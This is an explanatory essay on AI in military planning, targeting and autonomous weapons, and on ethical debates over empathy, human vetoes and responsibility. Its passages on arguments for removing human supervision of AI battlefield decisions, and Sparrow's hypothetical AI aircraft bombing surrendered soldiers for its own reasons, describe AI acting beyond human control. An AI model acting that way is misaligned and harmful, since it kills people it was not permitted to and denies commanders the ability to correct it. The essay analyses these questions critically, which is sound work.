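# AI in tactical command and war-gaming: delegated battlefield decisions and the place of human empathy

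## How battles are commanded and where AI enters

Tactical command means directing military units in a battle or engagement. Commanders seldom do it alone. In a brigade of several thousand soldiers, for example, staff officers study the ground and the enemy, draft plans, track fuel and ammunition, and propose what to attack. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used mostly for this staff work. Programs now sort sensor data, draft plans, play the enemy in simulated battles and rank targets. Some weapons also find and strike targets by themselves once a person has switched them on.

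These programs work in different ways. The oldest use rules written by programmers, such as what share of its vehicles a tank company loses per hour against a dug-in enemy. Anyone can read the rule and dispute it. For image recognition, engineers feed a neural network (a program with many adjustable numerical settings) large numbers of labelled pictures and adjust the settings until it sorts new pictures correctly. It can then mark a shape in drone video as a probable truck, but it cannot write an order. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in a similar way on large amounts of text. As Gallitelli (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, it picks up patterns in how words and concepts go together and uses them to generate new text. One model can therefore summarise a report, draft a plan and play an enemy general,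 though nobody wrote rules for any of those jobs. However, nobody can easily trace why it recommended one road over another, and its answers can change between runs. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked a Microsoft Copilot model of the GPT-4 generation about military uses and got a different list when they repeated the conversation on another day.

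### From an order to a strike

Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge at the edge of a town within 48 hours, so that another brigade can cross behind it. This example follows the steps in U.S. Army doctrine, and other armies plan in much the same way.

The staff starts with mission analysis. Officers read the order for the tasks it states (seize the bridge), the tasks it implies (clear the road leading there) and the limits on what the brigade may do (a hospital stands near the east bank). They also map the enemy. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe what AI could do at this stage. A language model can extract the tasks from the written order. Image recognition can mark vehicles in drone video, and other software can combine those sightings with other reports on one map. A generative model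 can then estimate where the unseen units are, using the terrain and the enemy's doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery behind a ridge. Park and colleagues would draw observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashes. The distinction matters because a plan may depend on the position of a gun battery that nobody has seen.

The staff next drafts courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which units do what, where and when. For the bridge, these might include an attack straight down the road at dawn, a night crossing upstream by boat, or a feint at the bridge while the main force uses a ford. A human staff usually has time for two or three, according to Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, whereas COA-GPT, an experimental U.S. Army system built around a language model, drafts them in seconds. Park and colleagues argue that current AI can generate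 every feasible option if it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. That condition is hard to meet in a war, and they propose a design but don't report a trial of it.

The staff then wargames each plan. One officer plays the enemy, others move the brigade's units across a map, and someone adjudicates, or decides what happens after each move. The result is a matrix of who does what and when against a given enemy plan, and *Small Wars Journal* adds a chart of the decisions the commander will probably face. Under American joint doctrine, each plan should be played against both the enemy's most likely plan and the most dangerous one, so three candidate plans require six games. A writer for CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, reports that the large joint headquarters manage one at most, using the commander's favourite plan. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*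 (Harrell, 2026), an account of how U.S. divisions plan during large-scale combat exercises, describes staffs that go from drafting a plan to choosing targets without a wargame.

AI could clearly help at this step, because a program can play the enemy and adjudicate many games in the time a staff needs for one. Park and colleagues say the simulations that staffs use today are mostly rule-based, and propose replacing them with models trained on doctrine, past battles and plans that officers judged best. Such a model might catch things that fixed rules miss, but it would also carry over the errors and gaps in those records.

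At the approval step, the operations officer briefs the results. The brigade commander, a colonel, can pick a plan, change it or send the staff back to work, and here chooses the ford. Software can show scores beside the options. Park and colleagues suggest scores for probability of success, estimated damage and reliability, each with an explanation of how the program reached it. They list no separate score for harm to civilians, although their terrain analysis marks hospitals and heritage sites.

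Targeting goes on throughout this planning. The wargame showed that enemy howitzers could wreck the crossing, so the staff puts them at the top of its list of high-payoff targets, those whose loss would most help the plan. The U.S. Army's manual *Army Targeting* (2023) also has the staff decide in advance how good the information must be before anyone fires. The staff might accept an error in a battery's location of 150 metres for cannon fire and a kilometre for attack aircraft. Software can apply such tests to many detections and rank those that pass. The Maven Smart System, a U.S. military intelligence platform that now includes Claude, already helps to prioritise targets.

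On the second night a drone finds four vehicles in an orchard, 200 metres from a farmhouse, and an image-recognition program labels them howitzers. The staff nominates them, meaning it proposes them for attack. (The U.S. Army uses the word more narrowly, for asking a higher headquarters to strike something on a unit's behalf.) In vetting, intelligence officers then check whether the information is accurate, without considering the law. In validation, targeting officers and a military lawyer check whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Work on a target can take months at a high headquarters but may take minutes in a brigade.

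Final approval belongs to the commander, who can delegate it. Whoever approves has three duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out covers AI like any other means of warfare:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
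- Precaution: take the feasible steps to verify the target and to spare civilians, for instance by using a smaller shell or waiting.

In the orchard, all three depend on who is in the farmhouse. A program can estimate blast effects and count the people visible on video. But according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they cannot pass that task to a machine.

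The colonel approves, and the guns fire. If she had sent an attack drone instead, AI could have steered it over the last stretch to the vehicle the drone's crew had picked. After the strike, analysts assess whether the shells hit, whether the howitzers can still shoot, and whether the enemy's artillery as a whole can still stop the crossing. They then recommend whether to strike again. Image recognition can help by comparing pictures from before and after. Drones used for this are not looking for the next target, and a unit may skip the assessment if it accepts the risk of not knowing the result. Errors in the assessment carry over into the plan, so a battery that the staff wrongly counts as out of action may still shell the ford.

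### Decision support, autonomous weapons and wargames

Nearly all the software discussed here is decision support, which gives a commander information, options or recommendations but does not itself act. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the functions of these systems into describing (flagging a vehicle), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move) and recommending.

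An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the ICRC, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon applies force when the readings match a general target profile. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. Such a weapon does not need AI. Landmines meet the definition, and so do the rapid-fire systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The attack drone at the orchard does not meet it, because its crew chose the vehicle and the drone only locked on to it. The same drone would have been an autonomous weapon if the crew had released it over the valley to hit any howitzer it came across, and that change may take only one software setting.

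Blanchard and Bruun call the risk from an autonomous weapon direct, because a false identification can lead straight to an attack. They call the risk from a decision-support system indirect, because harm follows only if a person acts on the false output. They add that the distinction can blur in practice, depending on how a force uses the system. An officer who approves everything on the system's list, for example, does very little to prevent its errors from leading to an attack.

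People confuse wargames with both. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make decisions and a person, rulebook or program determines the results. The colonel's staff used one to test a plan, but schools use them to teach, and researchers use them to study how people or language models behave in a crisis. These uses can be separate even within one army. According to an article from the U.S. Army's Fort Leonard Wood, the course for mid-career officers offers wargaming only as an elective in educational games, and staffs that have to test a real plan fall back on improvised rules. An experiment in which a language model plays a president provides evidence about the model's choices in that game, but it would take a separate test to find out whether the same model would rank targets badly for a brigade.

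### Who has to act

Writers on military AI classify human control by where the person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it, and attacking. The easiest way to tell the categories apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, the system may find the howitzers, identify them and aim the gun, but it does not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person stops it, so a supervisor who is distracted, slow or cut off by jamming in effect lets it fire. Many missile-defence guns work this way. The ICRC notes that a person supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, with mines as the exception.

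A veto is a person's power to stop an action that a machine has proposed or begun. A person in the loop uses it by withholding approval, while a person on the loop has to step in before the weapon fires. How effective the veto is depends on how much time and information that person has. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" also describe only the moment when force is released, not the earlier steps that put the target in front of that person.

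### How a recommendation shapes the decision

Suppose the colonel's screen showed four howitzers at the orchard, a confidence of 94 per cent, no civilians observed, and a recommendation to fire. She had about three minutes before the guns were likely to move. She was in the loop, and the decision was formally hers, but an image classifier had already labelled the vehicles as howitzers, and a ranking program had selected this orchard for her to look at instead of another field. "No civilians observed" might mean only that the drone never turned its camera on the farmhouse.

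Human staffs do this to commanders too. In From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), a former Army trainer describes staff officers crossing their fingers at the approval briefing, hoping the commander won't ask for a new plan. A new plan takes hours that the brigade may not have, so the recommended one has an advantage unrelated to its merits. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also warns in its planning handbook that early errors become more of a problem as planning goes on. A dashed symbol marking a suspected enemy position on the first map can become an approved target two days later.

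AI changes the pace of command because a program can send up recommendations faster than anyone can examine them. It also affects how far officers can question those recommendations. A colonel who doubts a captain's assessment can ask how the captain reached it, but a program may not explain its reasoning. Gallitelli argues that officers may then trust it too much, but may also distrust it when it is right. Blanchard and Bruun worry mainly about too much trust, with the human becoming a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends. Better software could ease some of this, for instance by showing that nobody had checked the farmhouse.

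The debate centers on two questions. The first is what a commander may delegate. Few people object to a program reading the division's order and listing the tasks. Many more would object to letting it decide that a farmhouse with a family inside is an acceptable loss, and most of the disagreement is about the steps in between. The second question is what is lost if the decision-maker cannot feel for the people affected. A program could be set to weigh harm to the family, and might do so more reliably than a tired officer, but it would not be troubled by that harm. Some people think that being troubled is one of the things that keeps soldiers from killing when they could, and that an army gives up that restraint when it hands the decision to a machine.

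## The argument that machine command removes empathy from war

People who fear that armies lose a restraint on killing when machines decide often call the loss "dehumanisation". The word covers four separate arguments:

- Restraint: soldiers sometimes decline to kill when the rules allow it, and machines will not.
- Dignity: a machine that kills someone wrongs that person, because it cannot grasp what a life is worth.
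- Moral distance: people who see others as data find it easier to order their deaths.
- Responsibility: when a machine chooses the target, it is unfair to blame anyone for the result.

Writers often make several of these arguments together, but different things would refute them. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) discusses the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and ethical objections that would apply whatever the technology could do. The dignity argument would apply even if machines never made a mistake. The restraint and moral distance arguments are largely predictions about how people and machines behave, so evidence could refute them.

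"Empathy" is ambiguous. Affective empathy means sharing or being moved by what another person feels. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks, feels or intends, without necessarily caring, as a con artist might. When Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, mention the fear of handing war to machines "incapable of empathy", the phrase could mean either. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, a study for the UN Human Rights Council, raises both without naming them. He writes that decisions over life and death may require compassion, which is affective. He also reports that robots have difficulty interpreting intentions and emotions, a cognitive limit that matters in wars where only a person's conduct shows whether he is a fighter. The cognitive gap has narrowed since 2013, because language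 models can now often identify what a person in a written account wants or fears, though this does not show that they care.

### Soldiers who decline to shoot

The restraint argument usually starts from the "naked soldier". As Zając recounts in *Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, the philosopher Michael Walzer coined the term in 1977 when discussing soldiers who did not want to shoot an unsuspecting enemy in their sights. The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath some 700 yards away. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot a man running along a trench while holding up his trousers, because such a man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, was aiming at an Austrian officer when the officer lit a cigarette.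 Lussu wanted one too, and could not shoot. He asked his corporal to do it, but the corporal also refused.

The rules of war allowed every one of these shots. Walzer accepted that and described the refusals as acts of kindness in which a soldier does less than the rules permit. Renic, in *Battlefield Mercy*, classes such acts as supererogation, meaning good deeds that nobody has a duty to do. IFSH's *New Publication*, a summary of the article, calls mercy a "meritorious non-duty" and lists empathy, self-reflection and the target's vulnerability as common prompts.

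The argument holds that the law of war sets a minimum standard, which some soldiers exceed because the enemy suddenly strikes them as a person like themselves. Since a machine built to follow the law will at best meet that minimum, the argument concludes that an army that replaces soldiers with machines will kill people whom soldiers would have spared. Heyns makes nearly the same argument when he warns against entities "calibrated not to go below what is expected of humans" but unable to rise above it.

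The argument depends on affective empathy. Lussu needed some cognitive empathy to see that the officer felt safe, but a sniper uses the same knowledge to choose when to shoot. Lussu did not shoot because the sight of the officer's cigarette moved him.

One objection is that this mercy may not be worth keeping. The philosopher Daniel Restrepo argues that soldiers should spare naked soldiers and that the spirit of the law already protects them. Zając replies that being vulnerable does not make a soldier innocent. A Taliban fighter may be helpless against a drone and still be terrorising the village where he sleeps. Soldiers who eat, wash and rest are also getting ready to fight again, and their officers would order them to do these things if they didn't. Most soldiers who die in war die because of some avoidable error. Nobody thinks a soldier should be spared because his rifle jammed, so Zając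 sees no reason to spare one who was careless about snipers. Another of Walzer's cases shows how sparing an enemy might endanger one's own side. A British officer at Anzio in 1944 had his men scare off a German who was wandering in the sunrise, and a sergeant complained that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

Zając's reply works against a duty of mercy, but it is a weaker objection to Renic's view that mercy is good even though nobody owes it. Whether mercy makes the world better then depends on what the spared soldiers go on to do, which the stories seldom include.

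Another objection is that programmers could give a weapon a rule against firing on men who are bathing, and it would spare them without feeling anything. But an army has little reason to write such a rule, since an enemy who learned of it could protect his guns by having men bathe next to them. Human mercy is harder to exploit because nobody can count on it. So the restraint argument probably holds in practice, even though machines could in principle be programmed to show restraint.

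### Arkin's case for machines without fear or rage

Soldiers feel pity in battle, but they also feel fear, rage and the wish to avenge a friend. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has built a case for military robots on that fact. Engineers can make robots without the emotions that drive soldiers to crimes, and a robot has no life to protect. A soldier who can't tell whether a man in a doorway is armed may shoot at once to survive, but an army could send a robot closer and have it fire only if the man fired first. Arkin also proposes an "ethical governor", software that would encode the law of war and the rules of engagement as explicit constraints and block any action that broke them.

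Arkin and others who defend autonomous weapons compare the machine with the soldier who would otherwise decide, so they do not have to show that it is perfect. Heyns concedes that human soldiers do not always set a high standard. He also accepts that robots would not act out of panic or spite, would not rape, and could leave a digital trail for investigators. If robots proved better than people at following the law, he notes, armies might even have an obligation to use them.

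Weighing Arkin's case against the restraint argument means asking whether soldiers kill more people out of fear, anger or confusion than they spare out of pity. Answering that requires data on how soldiers actually behave, because a few famous stories about naked soldiers cannot show which number is larger.

There are better replies to Arkin than the stories. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) doubts that programmers can turn the law into the constraints the governor needs. ICRC guidance sets three tests for when a civilian loses protection by joining the fighting: the act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night might be laying a mine or clearing a drain. The governor can block an attack on him only if some other part of the system has identified his intention correctly,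 so Arkin's robot needs a great deal of cognitive empathy, though it can do without affective empathy.

Asaro also points out that Arkin's premises do not justify autonomy. A soldier who steers a robot from a safe distance has no reason to shoot first out of fear, and a person still makes the decision. If software can tell civilians from fighters better than people can, soldiers can use it to inform their decisions. To argue that machines should decide because they classify better, a defender must also claim that people are too slow or that the enemy will jam the control link, claims which concern military advantage and have no bearing on mercy or cruelty.

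The other weakness is that Arkin's robot is only as restrained as its owner wants it to be. Heyns writes that robots would not deliberately make civilians suffer "unless specifically programmed to do so", and an army that meant to terrorise a town could leave out the ethical governor. Soldiers often carry out orders to terrorise civilians too, but some refuse, and a commander has to take that into account.

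### Whether a machine's decision wrongs the person it kills

The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) asks whether the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience allow a computer-controlled process to take the place of human decisions on force. The two phrases echo the Martens Clause, an old and binding provision of the law of war. Heyns thinks the answer may well be no, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

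1. Killing a person is acceptable, even in war, only if some human being has deliberated about it and taken on the cost of that death.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it has neither morality nor mortality.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, no human being has done it either.
4. The attack therefore wrongs that person, even if it is lawful in every other way and even if such weapons save lives on the whole.

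The conclusion applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians. Heyns also calls the point overriding, meaning that if it is correct, no gain in accuracy can outweigh it.

Asaro reaches the same conclusion through a legal argument. A person on trial has a right to have someone consider whether the rule fits the case, and a program that applied the rule automatically would deny that right, even if it rarely erred. He argues that the law of war contains a similar requirement, because combatants must weigh lives and use judgement, which presupposes that they are human. An officer can delegate the authority to kill to a subordinate, who then shares the responsibility, but not to a machine, which is not a responsible agent. Kahn (2022) calls this view "Prohibitionism".

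Asaro's argument does not depend on affective empathy. An officer who feels nothing for the enemy but thinks carefully about each attack would meet his standard, while a machine that could read terror perfectly in a man's face would not, because it would not understand why the man's life matters. Heyns brought affective empathy into the argument in a later article, where he wrote that the target of an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

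Older weapons are a problem for the first premise. A gunner who shells a map square does not know who is in it. A landmine may kill a soldier or, years later, a child. If it is wrong to kill anyone whose death no human has considered individually, then much of ordinary warfare is already wrong. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz respond to a similar objection, that an autonomous weapon can hardly be worse than a piloted drone when both carry the same missile and cause the same injuries. They answer that the wrong lies in how the autonomous system picks the target, since it cannot weigh what makes a person liable to attack. This answer distinguishes autonomous weapons from piloted drones, whose crews can weigh such things, but not from artillery barrages.

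The critics accept the comparison with mines. Heyns counts the missing human decision among the reasons for the ban on landmines, and Asaro lists mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. They could answer that an artillery commander has at least chosen the place and time and judged who was likely to be there. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over one valley for one hour, to attack only howitzers, has made much the same choice. Critics who make the dignity argument need to specify how specific the human decision must be. If every death needs its own decision, as Asaro's wording implies, the argument also rules out much lawful artillery fire. If a decision about a place, a time and a type of target is enough, some autonomous weapons meet the requirement.

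In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow, the philosopher who made the responsibility argument famous, finds a different weakness in the dignity argument. Its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. Heyns himself insists that "autonomous" weapons have nothing like free will or moral agency, which makes it hard for him to treat the robot as the killer. If the robot is just the means by which a commander kills, the claim that it shows disrespect rests on convention. By a similar convention, most societies treat mutilating a corpse as an insult, although the dead feel nothing, and people may come to see death by algorithm in the same way. Sparrow thinks this is enough to justify demanding a ban, even though the theoretical basis is weaker than critics have supposed.

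If machines would kill fewer bystanders, a villager who died because an army kept a tired human gunner out of respect for dignity would also have a complaint, and calling dignity an overriding principle does not answer it.

### Cold killing and the people who still decide

Arkin has in mind crimes of passion. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was done coldly, when officials sorted people into categories and had whole categories killed. Their explanation comes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's normal inhibitions. Authorisation means that someone in authority has approved the killing, so those below no longer treat it as their own decision. Routinisation breaks the work into small technical tasks, so people have few occasions to stop and question it. Dehumanisation denies the victims the standing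 that would make killing them seem wrong. Kelman thought dehumanisation also damages the killers, who stop acting on their own judgement.

Renic and Schwarz find all three in autonomous weapons. Operators treat the machine's output as a kind of authority because they rarely understand it well enough to challenge it. Their work is reduced to watching a screen and following a procedure. The target becomes a pattern of data that has passed a threshold. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, uses the phrase "digital dehumanisation" in its briefing *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation*.

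The evidence for this argument comes mostly from wars that people ran with numbers. In Vietnam, U.S. defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, measured progress by counting enemy dead. Troops came under pressure to produce bodies, and anyone in the loose dark clothes that many Vietnamese wore might count as an enemy. In the American drone campaigns, an intelligence source said analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". Barack Obama later recalled that the machinery had become too easy to use and that he had to remind those involved that "this isn't target practice".

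These cases support the claim that systems built on lists and figures can loosen restraint, but they are weaker evidence about machines. Nobody in Vietnam had an autonomous weapon, and the harm may have come less from the data than from promoting officers for body counts, which encourages killing with or without computers. Renic and Schwarz also chose cases that went badly, while armies also use systematic procedures to protect people, such as vetting targets before a strike. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic methods in war are not always harmful, and they say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

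Drone crews suffer emotional distress, although people often describe them as detached, as if they were playing a video game (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026, *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*). One likely reason for the distress is that they watch people die in high definition. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that the dehumanisation in the drone campaigns worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of the strikes themselves describe intimacy and strain. A pilot who has followed a man for a week knows him in a way that an official reading a list does not, so physical distance may matter less than what a person sees.

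If that is right, the moral distance argument is about affective empathy in the people who remain, which the design of the system can raise or lower. The argument also conflicts with proposals, such as that of the philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, to have machines take over so that soldiers are spared the psychological damage of killing. That damage is terrible, but the distress that harms a drone pilot may also be what makes her hesitate, so a machine that relieves her distress might well remove her hesitation.

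### Who takes the blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The attack is not a malfunction. The AI has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but none that could justify it. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

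He begins from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least this much, because otherwise it treats them as vermin. Their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why, and no court can enforce the laws of war if there is nobody to charge. He then considers who might be held responsible.

The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers did not intend and could not foresee, so blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

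The commander seems a better choice to hold responsible, since an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less control the officer has over it, and the less fair it is to punish her.

The remaining candidate for punishment is the machine itself. Punishment makes sense only if the one punished can suffer, and Sparrow requires suffering that people could pity, not just a mechanical fault. They would also have to feel that they had done the machine a grave wrong if they punished it and it later turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this test. If one did, losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in building it.

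Since none of the candidates can fairly be blamed, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them but are too young to be blamed.

This argument does not depend on the decision-maker having empathy of either kind, since a heartless officer can be as guilty as a kind one. Empathy matters here because people would have to feel it for the machine before they could punish it.

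Critics of this argument mostly deny that the machine chooses anything. The philosopher Deane Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller hold that people make every decision to kill and the weapon only carries it out. Schieman likewise argues that these machines are tools because they deserve neither praise nor blame, and that ordinary moral thinking about war is enough to work out who is at fault. Renic and Schwarz object that this describes an idealised weapon. Nobody writes out the rules of a trained system, and frequent updates make its behaviour hard to verify.

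The critics have the stronger argument about the weapons that exist now. Sparrow himself says that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and the responsibility gap arises only with machines that act for reasons of their own. Unpredictable behaviour alone does not create it. An officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do is reckless, and recklessness is an established ground for blame. If she knows how often the weapon errs and uses it anyway, she is responsible for taking that risk.

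Blame is harder to assign when everyone was reasonably careful and the system still killed the wrong people. Under the traditional rule, as Heyns explains, a commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if she knew or should have known of it and did nothing. An officer who cannot understand the software may meet neither condition. As possible remedies, Heyns lists naming the responsible person before a weapon is used, recording every lethal attack and reviewing the footage afterwards, splitting responsibility among those involved, amending the rules on command, and putting more of the burden on the state. Recording and review would help investigators find real fault. Naming someone in advance guarantees a defendant but does not answer Sparrow's original complaint that the punishment would be unfair. Fair punishment would require at least that the officer understood the risk and was free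 to refuse it.

### Planning software and autonomous weapons

Most of these writers had autonomous weapons in mind, and the four arguments carry over unevenly to planning software.

The restraint argument applies least to planning software. The colonel in the orchard example never saw the howitzer crews, and artillery commanders rarely do, so the software takes little mercy away from someone in her position. Automation might take some away lower in the chain of command. An analyst who watched the orchard for an hour could see a gunner hanging out his washing, but nobody would see him if an image classifier did the job in a second.

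The dignity argument allows software to advise. Asaro would welcome software that helps people tell civilians from fighters or find a less destructive plan, provided that a person decides. But he thinks a person's approval is not enough unless that person has time to deliberate, training, and good information, and is accountable for the result. Someone who presses a button for each target on a stream of names may be "no better than an automaton". The colonel, with her three minutes, came closer to that than her formal authority suggests. So the argument applies to planning software whenever approval has become a formality.

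The moral distance argument fits planning software best. In both Vietnam and the drone campaigns, people made the decisions and the system supplied figures and names. A commander who compares plans by their scores is in a similar position, and if no score measures civilian harm, as in the design by Park and colleagues, the commander can easily leave civilians out of the comparison. The same software could also warn that the farmhouse is unchecked, which would make the colonel more aware of the family there than a paper map did. Nobody dies in a wargame, but if the program that adjudicates it ignores civilians, the staff may choose a plan without having thought about civilians at all.

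Sparrow himself extends the responsibility argument to AI that gives advice. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it is doubtful that the pilot deserves the blame. Zampaglione and colleagues see the same problem in battlefield management systems that use AI agents, which set goals and plan actions by themselves. The parts of such a system can interact in ways nobody programmed, and commanders may then get unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

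How much blame a commander deserves seems to depend on what she could have checked. The pilot has only seconds to check anything. A staff that spends six hours on a plan can ask where a suspected gun battery came from and send a drone to look, and if it doesn't, the staff is at fault. Software that shortens those six hours to ten minutes puts the staff in a situation closer to the pilot's, with less time to check, even though a person still signs the order.

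### Claims that evidence could settle

No experiment can show whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide on a death. Much of the rest is open to testing:

- Soldiers often spare enemies out of pity. Interviews and combat records that showed many such refusals would support this. It would count against the claim if refusals were rare, or if most of them came from fear, confusion or exhaustion.
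- Machines would break the law of war less often than soldiers do. The fair test would put both in the same situations, including people who are surrendering or wounded and civilians carrying tools that look like weapons. Good results on familiar scenes would count for little if the machine failed on new ones or when an enemy set out to fool it.
- Seeing people as data makes commanders readier to kill them. Researchers could show officers the same target as a line in a table and as a person on video. More approvals for the table would support the claim, and equal numbers would weaken it.
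- People who approve a machine's recommendations still exercise judgement. They should then catch errors that researchers plant in the list, in the time that a real operation allows. If they approve bad targets about as often as good ones, their approval protects nobody.
- AI leaves nobody to blame for unlawful attacks. Inquiries that traced such an attack to particular people and their choices would count against this. Inquiries that ended with no one at fault, or that blamed only the last person to press a button, would count in its favour.

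## The case for delegating decisions and the limits of a human veto

Officers who want machines to make battlefield decisions seldom deny that human judgement is worth something. They argue that a force which waits for it will lose, for four reasons:

- Time: an incoming missile may leave a crew less than a minute, and an enemy gun can move before a staff has agreed what it is.
- Data: drones, satellites and intercepted signals produce far more than a staff can read.
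- Communications: a drone that has to ask before it fires is useless once the enemy jams its radio link.
- Competition: if the enemy lets machines decide, his forces may act several times before a human commander has acted once.

In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the U.S. Marine Corps War College, argues that any country that requires people to approve an AI's battlefield decisions, or even has them supervise with the power to override it, will lose. He describes thousands of drone swarms attacking by land, sea and air while software "command agents" shift drones between targets as losses mount, and argues that no person could follow such a battle. Even on a cautious estimate, he expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs every mental task at least as well as people do, by 2035, and he thinks an AI built only for fighting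 could arrive much sooner.

His evidence from real wars is thinner. He writes that the Maven system made American targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it ten times faster again, which allowed more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days. Those figures suggest that AI greatly speeds up the work leading to a strike, but they don't show what an army gains by also removing the officer who approves each strike. He names no force that lost a battle because it kept that officer.

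Rivals do put pressure on each other to delegate decisions to AI, and the need for speed is only one source of that pressure. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, Russia developed Svod, a system that combines battlefield data for commanders, partly because its officers were deciding too slowly. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, writes that China's military is testing whether AI can replace commanders its leader no longer trusts. Delegating because of distrust does not necessarily make a military fight better, but rivals may still copy the decision if they believe the other side will delegate first.

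Lacey would leave people only the decision whether to start a war, because false alarms have nearly caused a nuclear one. Yet he also wants weapons that fight back without permission if the enemy attacks first. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a machine that may return fire has to detect whether anyone has fired, and if it is wrong, it starts the war that he wanted a person to decide on.

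### Commander's intent, for people and for machines

Armies delegated decisions long before they had computers. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes one such approach, mission command, as rooted in decentralisation and subordinates' initiative. A commander states the purpose of an operation, called the commander's intent, and lets junior officers work out how to achieve it. At the bridge, the colonel's intent might be to get the other brigade across within 48 hours with the bridge still standing. A captain who found the ford flooded could then switch to boats without asking, even if the enemy had jammed his radio.

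Lacey wants to give machines the same kind of order, but his version would run to tens of thousands of pages and would be the last order that people gave before the fighting. He says it would be so long partly because an AI would pursue the intent "ruthlessly", whereas older plans could leave some moral limits unstated because planners trusted human commanders to make morally correct decisions. The colonel's intent can be short because she trusts the captain to know, without being told, not to take boats from families who are using them to escape.

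An AI that matched a good staff officer at every mental task could work from a short order, as the officer can. But if it needs every limit in writing, it will eventually meet a case the writers missed, and by then, on Lacey's account, the battle will be moving too fast for anyone to correct it. Lacey concedes that such systems may prove brittle when they meet something outside their training data.

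Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, also wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, and to judge them partly by how they perform when cut off from headquarters. His experience comes from a hobby, a group of agents in his basement that hunts for cheap computer hardware. But he notes that punishing an agent, unlike punishing a soldier, is pointless, as Sparrow also argued, so all of the responsibility stays with the commander. An agent's failure is also less likely to be isolated than a soldier's, because a thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw. Nichols would start by delegating intelligence and cyber operations and hold off on lethal force.

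### Judgement as a trained skill

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, thought that a good commander had *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp at a glance what matters in a confused situation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) use this idea to answer the case for delegation in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They stress that officers develop this ability through study, through service, and by making their own decisions when information is missing or contradictory. An officer who spends ten years approving a program's plans gets much less of that practice and may not recognise a bad plan.

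They also warn that if every headquarters uses similar models, an enemy who learns to fool one may be able to fool them all. Another danger they see is that whoever sets how much civilian harm a ranking program tolerates has made a political choice that the commander may never see. As remedies, they propose that officers write out the reasoning behind their decisions, that colleagues be assigned to argue against the plan, and that units stay able to work without the software.

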